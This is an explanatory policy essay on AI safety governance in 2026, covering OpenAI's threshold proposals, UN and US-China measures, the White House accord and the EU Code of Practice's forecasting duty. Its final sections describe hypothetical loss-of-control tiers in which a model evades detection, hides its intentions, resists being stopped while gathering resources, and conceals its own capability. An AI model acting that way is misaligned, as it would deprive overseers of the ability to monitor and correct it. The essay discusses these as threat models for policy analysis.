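OpenAI now presents the September pause as a sacrifice made without knowing whether other developers had similar standards. The proposals that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November would share that burden by requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing control of humanity's future, and that it asks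 other leading laboratories to take the same position. The proposals address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, because pausing puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals must meet the same conditions.

The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This is sensible, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Progress towards the threshold would be harder to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so others cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce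 the thresholds.

### The Global Call's deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026, with limits already in operation and strong enforcement. Governments have no such agreement, and four weeks is too short to negotiate one and put it into effect.

The United Nations discussed AI a good deal during the year, but its new bodies could not have produced the agreement because they have no power to forbid anything. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a regular dialogue among governments, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on the danger, but the briefing did not bind any of its members.

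Two days later, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* that China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Such a channel could help contain an accident or prevent a misunderstanding, but it does not prohibit either country from building anything.

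On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Its rules for how companies supervise themselves are voluntary. Outside auditors might still be useful, since OpenAI had none to approve its decision on Astra. But Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, so his government is unlikely to support a binding international limit soon.

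Some texts contain prohibitions, mostly on what people may do with AI. In November 2024, before the campaign began, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement matches one of the campaign's examples, though it is not a treaty. Another example is the ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, which took effect in the European Union on 2 December. Neither prevents a developer from building an AI that can copy itself or resist being switched off, so they do little to prevent loss of control.

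### Europe's duty to forecast

The European Union has gone further than most governments in asking developers for dates. The safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Those that sign must divide each major risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts that companies make together. Signatories must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

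This calls for people who can see the unreleased models to provide much of what a careful forecast needs. METR (2025) published a template with a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. But the full document goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. OpenAI's summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but gives no dates for them.

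OpenAI counts a risk as serious enough for this document if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than its Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm. The document's highest hacking tier has the same definition as Critical, which Astra has reached, so no higher tier remains to forecast for hacking. A higher tier does remain for loss of control. In the second tier, a model does complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably avoid detection. In the third, it surpasses the best experts at most complex projects and hides its intentions so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that can gather resources while people actively try to stop it.

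A published estimate for that third tier would be the closest thing to a developer's own date for crossing a loss-of-control threshold. It would need careful reading, because OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and a model at that level would have the ability but might not use it. The model might also conceal that it had reached the tier, so the company could record the crossing late or miss it. But publishing the dates would let outsiders compare developers' expectations and later check their accuracy. If only the AI Office sees the dates, nobody else can check whether the companies forecast better than outsiders.
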